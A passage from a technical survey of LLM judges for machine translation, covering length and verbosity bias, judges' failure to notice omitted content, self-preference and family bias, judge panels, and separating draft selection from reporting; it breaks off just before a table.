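Gemini reported 7 to 11 times as many errors as GPT-5.5. The two judges largely agree on fluency, but they disagree about which sets of translations contain more errors, because their correlations for errors are close to zero or negative. A difference in severity alone would leave these correlations high, since a stricter judge would still find the most errors where a lenient one does.

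GPT-5.5 reported very few errors. In translations from English by the two newer systems, it reported about one accuracy error per 50 documents, while Gemini reported almost three per document. GPT-5.5's short lists could mean that it overlooks errors in long texts, or that it is lenient at any length. Abdulmumin and colleagues did not have human annotators mark errors in the translations, so we can't tell which judge was closer to the truth.

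They report the average of the two judges and warn that the absolute counts depend on the judge. The average mostly reflects Gemini's judgments, since Gemini reported 87% of the accuracy errors. Both judges, however, found fewer accuracy errors in translations from English by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite than in those by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) used much longer texts in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*. They had language models translate the subtitles of five Soviet comedies, focusing on famous lines that Russian speakers quote as memes. A judge then read a film's complete subtitles in both languages, without a reference translation, and listed the errors.

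GPT-5.4 judged GPT-5.2's English translations of one film, *Ivan Vasilievich Changes Profession*, and flagged 573 issues in total. Those translations came from 11 different prompts, so the average is at most 52 issues per translation, in a film with 840 subtitles. Without a human count of the errors in the whole film, we can't tell how many GPT-5.4 missed.

Only 7% of the 573 issues concerned one of the famous lines. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared these complaints with notes that a human expert had approved, and rated 82% of the complaints as unnecessarily harsh. In one case, GPT-5.4 had marked wording that the expert approved as a major error for being too literal. Nobody checked the other 93% of the issues this way, so the 82% figure doesn't apply to them.

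The famous lines make up only 17 of the 840 subtitles (2%) but drew more than three times their share of the complaints, although Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that the judge focuses mostly on other lines. The judge seems to have detected that the famous lines were difficult but often flagged the wrong problem in them.

They also checked whether judges could tell which prompts had led to the best translations of the famous lines. A human evaluator ranked the prompts without knowing which translation came from which. The table gives the average correlation with that ranking for a judge that read the whole film, and for one that saw only the famous lines, each with an approved translation and an explanation:

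| Translator | Judge reads the whole film | Judge sees only the famous lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.12 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.21 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.32 | 0.73 |

The judges that read the whole film did no better than chance. GPT-5.4 judged the translations by GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the rest. Sonnet also judged the famous lines on their own, so for the two newer translators, the choice of judge can't explain the difference between the whole-film and famous-lines results.

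Length can't explain all of this either. The judge in the last column worked from an approved translation and an explanation. The human evaluator had scored only the famous lines, while the other judge was assessing the entire film. Three learned metrics also failed to match the human ranking when they scored the famous lines alone. For lines like these, a shorter text isn't enough, and a judge apparently also needs to know what makes a translation good.

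## Whether judges prefer the shorter of two equally good translations

A translation can be shorter because it puts the same content in fewer words or because it has less content. The sentence "His doctor told him that it was time for him to give up smoking" has 14 words. "His doctor told him to quit smoking" and "It was time to give up smoking" each have seven, a length ratio of 0.5, but the first loses almost nothing while the second leaves out the doctor.

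A judge could therefore score a shortened translation higher, as in the DeepSeek example, either because it prefers brevity itself or because it fails to detect what is missing. To test for a preference for brevity, researchers need pairs of translations that differ in length but are equally complete and good. Zhang and colleagues built such pairs for their second experiment.

### Paraphrases of equal quality

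The test used human translations between English and ten other languages, in chunks of 200 to 500 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, paraphrased the translations, which gave each source text a shorter and a longer version. After an automatic filter based on MetricX scores, two annotators per language pair checked 1,851 pairs of versions. Only the 1,759 pairs in which they judged both versions equally good were kept.

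The annotators rejected only 5% of the pairs. The filter may have already removed the bad ones, or the annotators may have been lenient, since small differences are easy to miss in a text this long.

Three learned metrics and three AutoMQM judges then scored each translation separately, without a reference. Here, a judge "prefers" one of the two versions when it gives that version the smaller penalty.

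The scoring of ties matters a great deal. Penalties for errors are whole numbers, so a judge often arrives at the same total for both versions, while a learned metric outputs decimals and almost never does. Zhang and colleagues count 1 when the shorter version scores better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when the longer one scores better. The average is the preference for the shorter version, and an unbiased metric should come out at 50%:

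| Metric | Usable pairs | Shorter scores better | Tie | Longer scores better | Preference for shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX-24 (learned) | 1,759 | 54.0% | 0.5% | 45.5% | 54.2% |
| CometKiwi (learned) | 1,759 | 55.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
| xCOMET-XL (learned) | 1,759 | 53.2% | 0.0% | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 731 | 43.5% | 14.5% | 42.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (judge) | 940 | 40.4% | 18.2% | 41.4% | 49.5% |
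| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 1,759 | 35.7% | 11.7% | 52.6% | 41.5% |

Qwen3-8B chose the shorter translation in 40.4% of comparisons and the longer one about as often, and the rest were ties. Counting ties as losses for the shorter version would wrongly suggest a bias against short translations.

The learned metrics slightly preferred the shorter version. MetricX-24 preferred it 56.4% of the time in translations out of English, and CometKiwi preferred it 60.4% of the time in translations into English. CometKiwi's overall rate of 55.3% implies that it was close to neutral in translations out of English.

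None of the LLM judges shares this preference. Llama and Qwen favour neither version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favours the longer one, with figures of 40.6% and 42.2% for the two directions. The standard error for 1,759 pairs is about 1.2 points, so Gemini's result is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the growing-passage experiment, which also used Llama and Qwen, judges deducted more points as a text got longer. Each segment added to a passage brought new content in which a judge could find errors, whereas the extra words in a longer paraphrase add no content. Both results make sense if the number of errors a judge lists depends on how much content it reads and hardly at all on how many words express it.

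It is unclear why Gemini 2.5 Flash favors the longer version. The prompt lists omission as a type of error, and Gemini may count a compact phrase as an omission. The longer versions may also be slightly better in ways the annotators missed. In that case, Gemini would be right and the learned metrics, which favor the shorter version in the same pairs, would be wrong.

### A claim that used to be broader

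The paper first appeared in October 2025, and its January 2026 revision still stated that quality estimation metrics in general prefer shorter translations. Zhang and colleagues had tested only two metrics, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, and no LLM judges. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write five paraphrases of each human translation, then scored the shortest and the longest. The average preference for the shorter version ranged from 55% to 64%, depending on the metric and the translation direction. Three LLM judges have since been tested, and the claim holds only for the learned metrics.

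Even for the learned metrics, "a preference for shorter translations" is a loose description. The January revision gives the results by language, and for translations into English some of them conflict:

| Source language | Pairs | MetricX-24: preference for shorter | CometKiwi: preference for shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 83 | 36.1% | 74.7% |
| Hindi | 116 | 75.9% | 42.2% |

Both metrics scored the same pairs, so if shortness itself raised their scores, they should agree on whether shorter versions score higher. It seems more likely that each metric responds to particular wordings, which are more common in the shorter versions for one language and in the longer versions for another.

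Zhang and colleagues also considered whether the preferences reflect how long translations normally are. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same content, and a metric might favor translations of the usual length. For each language pair, they calculated the average ratio of translation length to source length in the human translations and correlated it with the metric's preference. They did this for six metrics in both translation directions. Only one of the 12 correlations was statistically significant (0.69, for CometKiwi into English), and it was not significant when they used ranks. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 12. With ten languages each, though, the tests could have detected only a strong relationship.

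### Small gaps and few judges

Most of the 1,759 pairs differ by no more than 20 tokens, roughly a tenth of a chunk or less. R1's translation of the TED talk was almost 280 words, or 35%, shorter than V3's. A gap that large could easily affect a judge's choice even if a 20-token gap doesn't.

More of the January pairs differed substantially in length, so they give some indication of the effect of larger gaps. In the pairs translated out of English, pooled over the ten languages, MetricX-24 rated the shorter translation better in 56% of those that differed by at least 2.5% and in 58% of the 290 that differed by at least 15%. The larger gap made little difference, but MetricX-24 is a learned metric, and nobody has run the same check on an LLM judge with gaps as large as R1's.

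The results for Llama and Qwen come from only part of the data, because both models often failed to return a machine-readable error list and a pair counted only if both lists were readable. Llama's replies were readable 58% of the time, with almost no difference between shorter and longer translations. The failures therefore don't obviously favour either length, though the remaining pairs may be untypical in other ways.

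That leaves Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a full set of results, and two models with 8 billion parameters. The experiment included no GPT, Claude or DeepSeek judge. The texts were a few paragraphs long at most, so the results are weak evidence about whole articles. The pairs were selected partly with MetricX, so its result is the least independent of the six.

### Padding in chatbot answers

Outside translation, the usual complaint is that judges favour long answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this verbosity bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and lengthened them by repeating the list items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the repetitive version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

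Crude repetition may have made GPT-4 look better than it was. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, used ordinary conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful of two assistants. Longer replies can be more helpful, so they measured how much a judge's errors depend on length:

verbosity bias = error rate when people preferred the shorter reply − error rate when people preferred the longer reply

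A judge scores 0 if it disagrees with people equally often when they prefer the shorter reply and when they prefer the longer one. A negative score means the judge prefers short replies. GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43, so GPT-4 disagreed with people far more often when they had preferred the shorter reply.

Even in 2023, whether judges preferred longer or shorter texts depended on the task. Saito and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 preferred short summaries, mainly when it graded each one separately.

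More recent judges differ in how much they prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, then calculated the share of verdicts for the expansion minus the share for the original. Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the expansion. GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) were close to neutral, given a standard error of up to 0.14 with 50 pairs.

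Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only judge in both this test and the translation experiment. On the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, +0.24 is a 38% preference for the shorter text, close to the 41.5% for translations. The two tests differ in many other ways, so the match may be a coincidence, but both suggest that this model prefers longer texts.

All five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one that Soumik had cut to about 40% of its length. So even judges that don't prefer padded answers can prefer complete ones, at least when the cut is that severe.

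The newest models seem to have moved toward brevity. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave judges 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers reached the right result, but one was clearer. They then padded one answer with redundant sentences and counted how many verdicts changed, less the number that change when the judge simply sees the same prompt again. Padding the better answer does harm if the judge dislikes padding, and padding the worse one does harm if the judge likes it:

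| Judge | Changed verdicts per 100, better answer padded | Changed verdicts per 100, worse answer padded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly favored padded versions, while all five models from 2026 favored unpadded ones, despite a prompt to ignore length. Lukassen and colleagues based their test on a benchmark that had padded only the worse answer. That benchmark could not reveal a bias against padding, because a judge with that bias would still pick the better answer.

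This may not be a bias. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and redundant sentences make it less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions. It used only one measure and one set of instructions, and it warns against generalizing the result.

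Findings about chatbot answers do not transfer neatly to translation, because a translator may not add useful material as a chatbot may. MQM treats added content as an error, so a judge applying it is following its instructions when it marks down a padded translation. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024), which examined systems in the 2024 WMT translation task, uses "verbose" for outputs that refuse to translate, offer several alternatives or explain the choice of words. Existing metrics penalized such outputs, so they would seem to prefer short texts to anyone who looked only at length.

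### Brevity and the DeepSeek example

If the unnamed judge was a GPT-4 model, it probably didn't prefer shorter translations, because the 2023 GPT-4 tended to prefer longer replies and GPT-4o was roughly neutral in both tests of padding. How a DeepSeek judge responds to length is an open question, but the results from the three LLM judges in the translation experiment give no reason to expect it to prefer short translations. The models that penalize padding came out after the example, and V3's translation was shorter than the original talk, so it wasn't padded anyway.

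A general preference for shorter translations is therefore a poor explanation for R1's higher score. The judge may have failed to detect the missing content or favored R1's style, or the half-point difference may be due to chance.

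## Whether judges notice missing content

A judge that lists errors for a whole document may report a missing passage as a single omission, which costs 5 points under MQM if the judge rates it as major. The passage can't add any other penalties, because text that nobody translated contains no mistranslations. Suppose that one translation is complete but has six minor errors, and that another leaves out 40% of the text and gets the rest right:

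| | Complete translation | Shortened translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor errors | 6 × 1 | 0 |
| Major omissions | 0 | 1 × 5 |
| **Total penalty** | **6** | **5** |

The shortened translation wins even though the judge found the omission. If the judge had missed it, the totals would be 6 and 0.

A shortened translation can have a lower total penalty than a complete one even if the sentences it keeps contain errors. Leaving out a passage adds 5 penalty points but removes the penalties for any errors in that passage, so the total falls whenever those penalties exceed 5 points. In the 40-sentence example that showed the blind spot of Focus Sentence Prompting (FSP), every sentence had one minor error, worth 1 point. The complete translation has 40 penalty points, and dropping 16 sentences reduces the total to 29 (40 − 16 + 5).

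Human annotators mostly avoid this problem because they mark one segment at a time. If each of the 16 missing sentences is a separate segment with a major omission, the omissions add 80 penalty points instead of 5, and the shortened translation loses with a total penalty of 104 points against 40. A judge that returns one list for the whole document would have to list all 16 omissions to get the same result. That seems unlikely, since prompted judges already list too few errors in long texts.

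### Dropped subjects and objects

All of this assumes that the judge notices the omission. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short passages. GPT-4o-mini translated the passages into English and then made altered copies of the translations, some missing a subject and others missing an object. In one copy, "persuade the state of Lu to remain neutral" became "persuade to remain neutral". Other copies had different errors or harmless edits, such as new sentence breaks. The LLM judge was GPT-5-mini, run with both the single-score GEMBA prompt and GEMBA-MQM.

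Quinjica and colleagues report 1,031 pairs with errors, but both annotators rejected 208 of these as faulty. The other 823 include 82 dropped objects and 87 dropped subjects. The published estimates appear to use only the 823 pairs.

According to the paper, GEMBA wrongly scores translations with a dropped subject or object above the originals. The estimates don't support this. They show how far the score fell after an edit, in standard deviations, and a higher number means a larger drop:

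| Metric (no reference) | Dropped object | Dropped subject | Harmless edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEMBA, single score | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.78 to −0.65 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.51 to −0.33 |
| MetricX-24 | about 0.6 | 0.50 | −0.56 to −0.17 |

None of the four GEMBA estimates for omissions differs significantly from zero. Standardising normally includes subtracting the average, and the estimates for each GEMBA prompt do average almost exactly zero across all the accepted pairs. So an estimate of zero means that the score fell by that metric's average drop over all the edits, not that it stayed the same. Those edits include drastic ones, such as replacing the English with modern Chinese.

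The harmless edits are a better baseline. Omissions lowered GEMBA's scores by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations more than those edits did, so GEMBA does penalise a dropped subject or object. The gap for MetricX-24 is larger, at 0.9 to 1.0, but the two gaps are only roughly comparable because each metric has its own standard deviation. GEMBA penalised the passages in modern Chinese heavily, which makes its other effects look smaller, while MetricX-24 failed to penalise them.

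Quinjica and colleagues suggest that MetricX-24 did well because its training data included artificial examples of incomplete translation. But Wang and colleagues found that MetricX was only weakly sensitive to the removal of one or two whole sentences from a longer text. So a metric that detects a missing word in a short passage may fail to detect a missing sentence in a document.

### Omissions that leave fluent text

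Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal point out in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) that a judge can detect a missing paragraph only by comparing the translation with the source, because the remaining text is usually still grammatical. A judge can often spot a missing object from the English alone, since the omission tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

A metric that receives the source text may not rely on it. Gain and colleagues replaced the source sentences of 6,902 good translations with unrelated ones, and the average COMET score fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. When they replaced the references instead, it fell to 0.45, so COMET mostly compares a translation with the reference. An LLM judge may use the source differently.

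*ACES* (2022), a collection of test cases for translation metrics, includes omissions that don't break the grammar. To create them, a script deletes a phrase from a source sentence, and a translation system translates both the full and the shortened sentence. The translation of the shortened sentence reads naturally but lacks the phrase. A judge that penalises it must have compared it with the full source or a reference.

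Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 can find omissions in single sentences when the prompt asks about little else. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024), GPT-4 checked translations for omitted or invented content and replied with only a coverage percentage. Translations that human annotators had labelled free of both faults scored higher than the rest, and those with the most severe label scored extremely low. The most severe cases are easy to recognise because almost nothing in them matches the source. The test also combined omissions with invented content, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-4 detects omissions alone.

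Completeness ratings exist for whole documents, but no one has tested whether they are right. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* did not test whether the ratings for its 500 documents would fall if text were deleted, so a high rating could mean that a translation is complete or that the judge missed a gap.

*Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations* (1996) simulated omissions as long as a typical sentence or paragraph at random positions in a text, then checked whether a program found them. The same method would work for an LLM judge, but there appears to be no published test of this kind on whole documents. The best evidence about longer texts therefore comes from other tasks.

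### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested whether language models can find missing text when they have the original beside it. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and lists of code changes, and asked 14 models to name the missing lines. The originals averaged 2,700 tokens. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of missing lines that a model named with the share of its answers that were correct:

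| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |

A simple program could solve this task perfectly by comparing the lines, but GPT-4o and R1 did poorly on it. This is relevant to the DeepSeek example because Guo and colleagues name GPT-4 and DeepSeek as the usual judges. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

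Insertions were far easier to find than deletions. When Fu and colleagues added lines to the poems instead of deleting them, three models scored nearly 99.5, compared with 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 on deletions. But the added lines came from Harry Potter, so their style probably made them stand out in a poem. An addition to a translation may fit in much better.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) made the insertions harder to spot. Qwen2.5 models reviewed answer keys in which two answers were missing or two plausible but wrong ones had been added:

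| Model size | Wrong answers caught | Missing answers named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 10% |
| 14 billion | 86% | 15% |
| 72 billion | 86% | 38% |

The largest model found more of the missing answers, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each key that was already correct. In one respect, this task is harder than checking a translation, because the models had no source text and had to think of the missing answers themselves.

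Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of its input. A model can't attend to a deleted line as it can to an added one. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing. The average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning, rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and that of GPT-4.1-mini from 35.5 to 52.1. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed where lines were missing and how many the models had to name.

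The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that deleting a larger share of the lines creates longer gaps, which a model can fill all at once. If they are right, a judge may notice a missing paragraph more easily than the same number of sentences missing from different places. But a judge of translation has to compare text in two languages, while these models only had to compare identical lines.

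### Missing facts in clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to judging translations. Software writes a note from the audio of a medical consultation, and an LLM judge checks the note against the transcript. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by a single error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

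They tested eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model without reasoning. The versions differed in whether the judge checked only the accuracy of the note or also its completeness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it judged the note once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half the share of ties

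Across the eight versions, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Guessing would give 0.50.

Four of the eight prompts told the judge to check only whether the transcript supported the note, so it isn't surprising that those versions missed omissions. The other four also asked whether anything important was missing:

| Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
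| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes or no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter most in practice, because a judge normally sees one note and has no flawless copy to compare it with. The yes-or-no judges flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions but also almost a third of the complete ones. The scoring judges flagged few notes of either kind.

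Some omissions were only partial, because clinical notes often repeat facts. In 57 pairs, the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, and the best judge scored 0.53, close to guessing. It scored 0.69 when the fact was removed entirely, which is a fairer comparison to a dropped passage in a translation. That is still far below the 0.94 for added or altered facts.

A Gemini model showed the same gap. With two of the eight prompts, it scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But it was more useful on single notes. In the better version, it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues couldn't turn off its reasoning, so the improvement may come from the reasoning or from the model itself.

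### Remedies that failed

Asking the judge about completeness raised its paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average, and so did asking for a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Combining eight answers raised it by about 0.04. None of these changes made the judge reliable on single notes.

Changing the wording of the prompt didn't help much either. One prompt that Fox and colleagues already used in production included a line saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting this line barely changed paired discrimination, which was 0.51 instead of 0.52. Telling the judge to report omissions raised it to 0.56, and the judge then flagged 25.6% of the notes with omissions, up from 16.4%. It flagged 12.1% of the complete notes with either wording.

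Fox and colleagues also had a program rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that scored better. The two final prompts did no better than the originals on new consultations.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference in a different task. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find errors in written reasoning about an image. They detected 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error, while the share of false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then also flagged half of the correct texts.

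MQM prompts already list omission as a type of error, so LLM judges of translation may have most of this benefit. The judges in Fox's study had a vaguer instruction, to check whether anything important was missing. They also had to compare two long texts, which may be why better wording helped them so little.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues had more success when they replaced the general question about missing content with many specific ones. They built a pipeline that works in four steps:

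1. A model lists the medically relevant facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes doubtful or repeated facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

A simpler version, without the second step, helps to show which part of the method matters. These results all come from the same 131 pairs with omissions:

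| Method | Paired discrimination on omissions |
| --- | --- |
| One overall score | 0.57 |
| One overall score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 0.63 |
| One overall score, with reasoning | 0.67 |
| One overall score, with the list and reasoning | 0.70 |
| A separate verdict on each fact, without reasoning | 0.79 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.57 to 0.79. Most of the rest comes from making the judge decide about each fact separately.

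A single request can also work if the prompt describes the same procedure. One of the automatically written prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Without reasoning, this prompt was no better than the others, apparently because the judge had no room to carry out the steps. With reasoning, it found more omissions than the pipeline did:

| Method | All notes with omissions flagged | Notes with critical omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
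| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single request with reasoning | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods are far better than the eight original versions, but they still miss most omissions. The pipeline costs about ten times as much per note, but its warnings are easier to check because it identifies the missing fact.

The pipeline could have an unfair advantage because Fox and colleagues created the omissions with a similar procedure, listing facts in the transcript and deleting one from the note. They answer that a separately written method with its own list of facts reached 0.80 on the same pairs. A doctor also sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, but the doctor was a co-author and ten notes is a small sample.

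They also chose the rules for flagging a note after seeing some of the results. The rule for the single request failed on real notes from commercial products until they reset its threshold. The exact percentages may therefore not hold elsewhere, but the advantage of separate verdicts is large enough to take seriously.

### Applying the method to translation

The method is easier to apply to translation than to clinical notes, because a note may leave things out but a translation normally should not. When Fox and colleagues changed the pipeline to flag missing facts of medium importance as well, it caught 59.0% of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones, since good notes often leave such facts out.

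The same difficulty arises with summaries. *OmitEHR* (2026) checked 25 summaries of hospital stays, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the 100 sentences in each patient's records that a model had ranked as most important. A quarter of these sentences had no counterpart in the summary. Someone then has to decide which of the missing sentences the summary should have included. Translations rarely require that decision, so the source sentences can serve as the list of content to check for.

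A judge would then go through the source and check whether the translation contains each sentence, whereas FSP goes through the translation.

A large omission from a translation should also be easier to detect than a single fact missing from a note. In one test by Fox and colleagues, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so the average was a poor way to tell them apart. A translation that lacks 40% of its source sentences would score about 60%, and a judge using this method should not mistake it for a complete translation. If one of 40 sentences were missing, however, the score would fall by only 2.5 points, and the average would again be a poor way to detect the omission.

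The order of the text helps too, because translations mostly follow their source. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) used a program that matches words across two whole documents, and the program detected omissions about as well as additions. So omissions are not necessarily harder to find than additions if the method compares the two texts systematically.

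An LLM may be unable to check a whole document for missing sentences in one step. Wastl and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4-mini to match the words in a text with those in its translation. Its error rate (0 is perfect, and 1 means no match is correct) was 0.18 to 0.63 for single sentences, depending on the language pair, but 0.94 to 1.00 for whole documents. Matching every word is much harder than checking whether a sentence is present, but the result is another reason to ask an LLM about one sentence at a time.

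Repeated content could still cause errors. In the clinical notes, the pipeline never flagged a fact as missing if the note repeated it elsewhere. A translation judge could accept a dropped sentence because a similar one appears later. Asking the judge whether the sentence's translation appears between those of its neighbours would reduce this risk.

False alarms also become more likely as a document gets longer. If the judge wrongly reports 1% of translated sentences as missing, and these errors are independent, a complete translation of 40 sentences has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Flagging a translation only when the judge reports two neighbouring sentences as missing would cut that chance to about 0.4%. This rule would still catch a dropped paragraph but miss a single dropped sentence.

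## Safeguards: independent judges and completeness checks

Self-preference and missed omissions need different safeguards. A judge that did not produce any of the translations may still overlook a dropped paragraph. A completeness check can find the missing paragraph, but it does not correct a judge's preference for its own style.

### A judge from another maker

Using a judge whose developer has no system in the comparison guards against self-preference without adding requests. It also guards against family bias, but it may rule out the best judge available.

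Excluding the judge from the models being tested isn't enough, because the judge may still favor other models from its own family. *DITING* (2025), a benchmark for translating web novels, uses DeepSeek-R1 as its judge and therefore doesn't test R1 as a translator. It still tests DeepSeek-V3, which comes first with 5.16 points to GPT-4o's 5.09. A slight family bias could produce a lead that small, though V3 may deserve first place.

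Gao and colleagues found a bias toward the judge's own model family in translation, though only on single sentences. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B judge pairs that included translations by slightly older models from the same series. Each judge chose its own series' translations more often than the other judges or the human annotators chose them. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using judges from the same family as the systems being judged. None of the six systems they rank is from the same family as their main judge, R1.

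A different maker doesn't guarantee a different taste, however. If one company trained its model on another's output, the two may share a style.

### What a panel averages out

A panel of judges from several makers limits the influence of any one of them, at a cost that grows with each member. In this invented example, system B is 1 point better than system A, but the first judge comes from A's maker and adds 6 points to A's score:

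| Judge | Score for A | Score for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same maker as A | 90 | 85 |
| Outside judge 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Outside judge 2 | 84 | 85 |
| **Average** | **86** | **85** |
| **Median** | **84** | **85** |

Averaging reduces the bonus from 6 points to 2, which is still enough to put the wrong system first. The bonus doesn't affect the median here, and it wouldn't affect a majority vote either. If A, B and a third system each had a judge on the panel with the same bias, all three averages would rise by 2 points and their order would be right, but a fourth system without a judge would be at a 2-point disadvantage.

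A panel of judges does not correct a bias that all its members share. If every judge adds 2 points for phrasing typical of language models, the average and the median both rise by 2 points, however many judges there are.

*From Utterance to Vividity* (2026), a study of subtitle translation, averages scores from DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-5 judges. It also reports each judge's scores separately, which lets readers look for family bias. In one comparison, all three judges rated DeepSeek-V3.1's translations more natural than GPT-4o's. The gap was 0.7 points with the DeepSeek judge, 1.2 with Claude and 5.7 with GPT-5, which is the opposite of what family bias would produce.

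Judges also share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that such a panel is worth depends on how strongly the errors correlate:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. At the same correlation, three judges would give 1.7, and adding more judges could not raise the result above 2.6.

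Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 67.5% for its average member. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which judge to trust can still use a panel to protect against choosing a poor one.

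When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost never all make the same mistake.

Results are similar on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges comparing chatbot answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. Asking one model repeatedly can be even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula above, three such votes are equivalent to barely more than one independent vote.

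These studies don't cover translation, and they measure errors on single items. When judges rank translation systems, many of the errors they share may cancel out, but overlooked omissions don't, because they always help the system that leaves more out.

### Separating selection from reporting

A judge that picks the best of several drafts shouldn't also be used to measure how good the result is. In the Sanskrit pipeline described earlier, scores from the judge that picked the best of five drafts showed a large gain, but an outside judge's scores showed almost none.

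Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this problem metric interference. A 7-billion-parameter translation model produced 20 candidates for each Chinese text in a WMT test set, and one metric chose among them. Two of the metrics were LLM judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. Higher is better in every column, and chrF measures overlap with the reference in short character sequences:

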